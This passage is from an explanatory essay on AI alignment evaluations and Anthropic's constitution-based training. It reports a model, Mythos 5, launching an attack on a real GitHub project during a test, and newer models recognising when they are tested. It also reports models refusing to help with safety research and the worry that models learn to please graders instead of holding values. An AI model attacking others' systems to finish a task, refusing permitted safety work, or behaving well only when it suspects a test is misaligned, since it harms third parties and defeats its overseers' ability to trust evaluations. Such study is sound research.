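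The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0–13%. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of the simulated exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better values or are better at recognising tests, the difficulty that the commenter on the Foresight post described in 2009.

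### Explaining values to the model

Anthropic's approach to training depends on its models having the understanding that these tests cast doubt on. In January 2026 the company replaced a list of separate principles with a new constitution for its general-access Claude models. The new constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, because Anthropic hopes Claude will apply those reasons to cases that no list covers. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes matters. Because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, Anthropic also asks Claude to generally put safety before its other aims. Safety here mainly means not undermining human oversight.

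This combines the Foresight post's advice to build a machine that understands what people want with the deference that Hadfield-Menell and others studied. Explanations have an advantage over rules, since a household robot that knows why people keep birthday cakes doesn't need a rule about fridges. But Mythos 5 understood that its attack would harm someone, and a direct prohibition affected it much more than that understanding did. The prohibition may have worked by telling the model that the attack would not count towards its task, in which case it relied on the same motive that led to the attack. Either way, the result is a reason to keep some firm rules.

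The incident doesn't cleanly test the constitution, because the constitution covers general-access models and Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. Other measurements of finished models are more encouraging. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed case of four leading models sabotaging safety research, although some often refused to help with it. Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because people can see it and give the work to someone else.

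The effect of explaining values to a model depends on the goal the model already had. A detailed account of its developers' values is equally useful whether its goal is to act on them or to get a high score from a grader who shares them. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Their own method could help to distinguish the two kinds of model. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that graders reward following the constitution and another that they reward ignoring it, then see whether the copies behave differently. Even this may be difficult with newer models, since GPT-5.5 sometimes recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.
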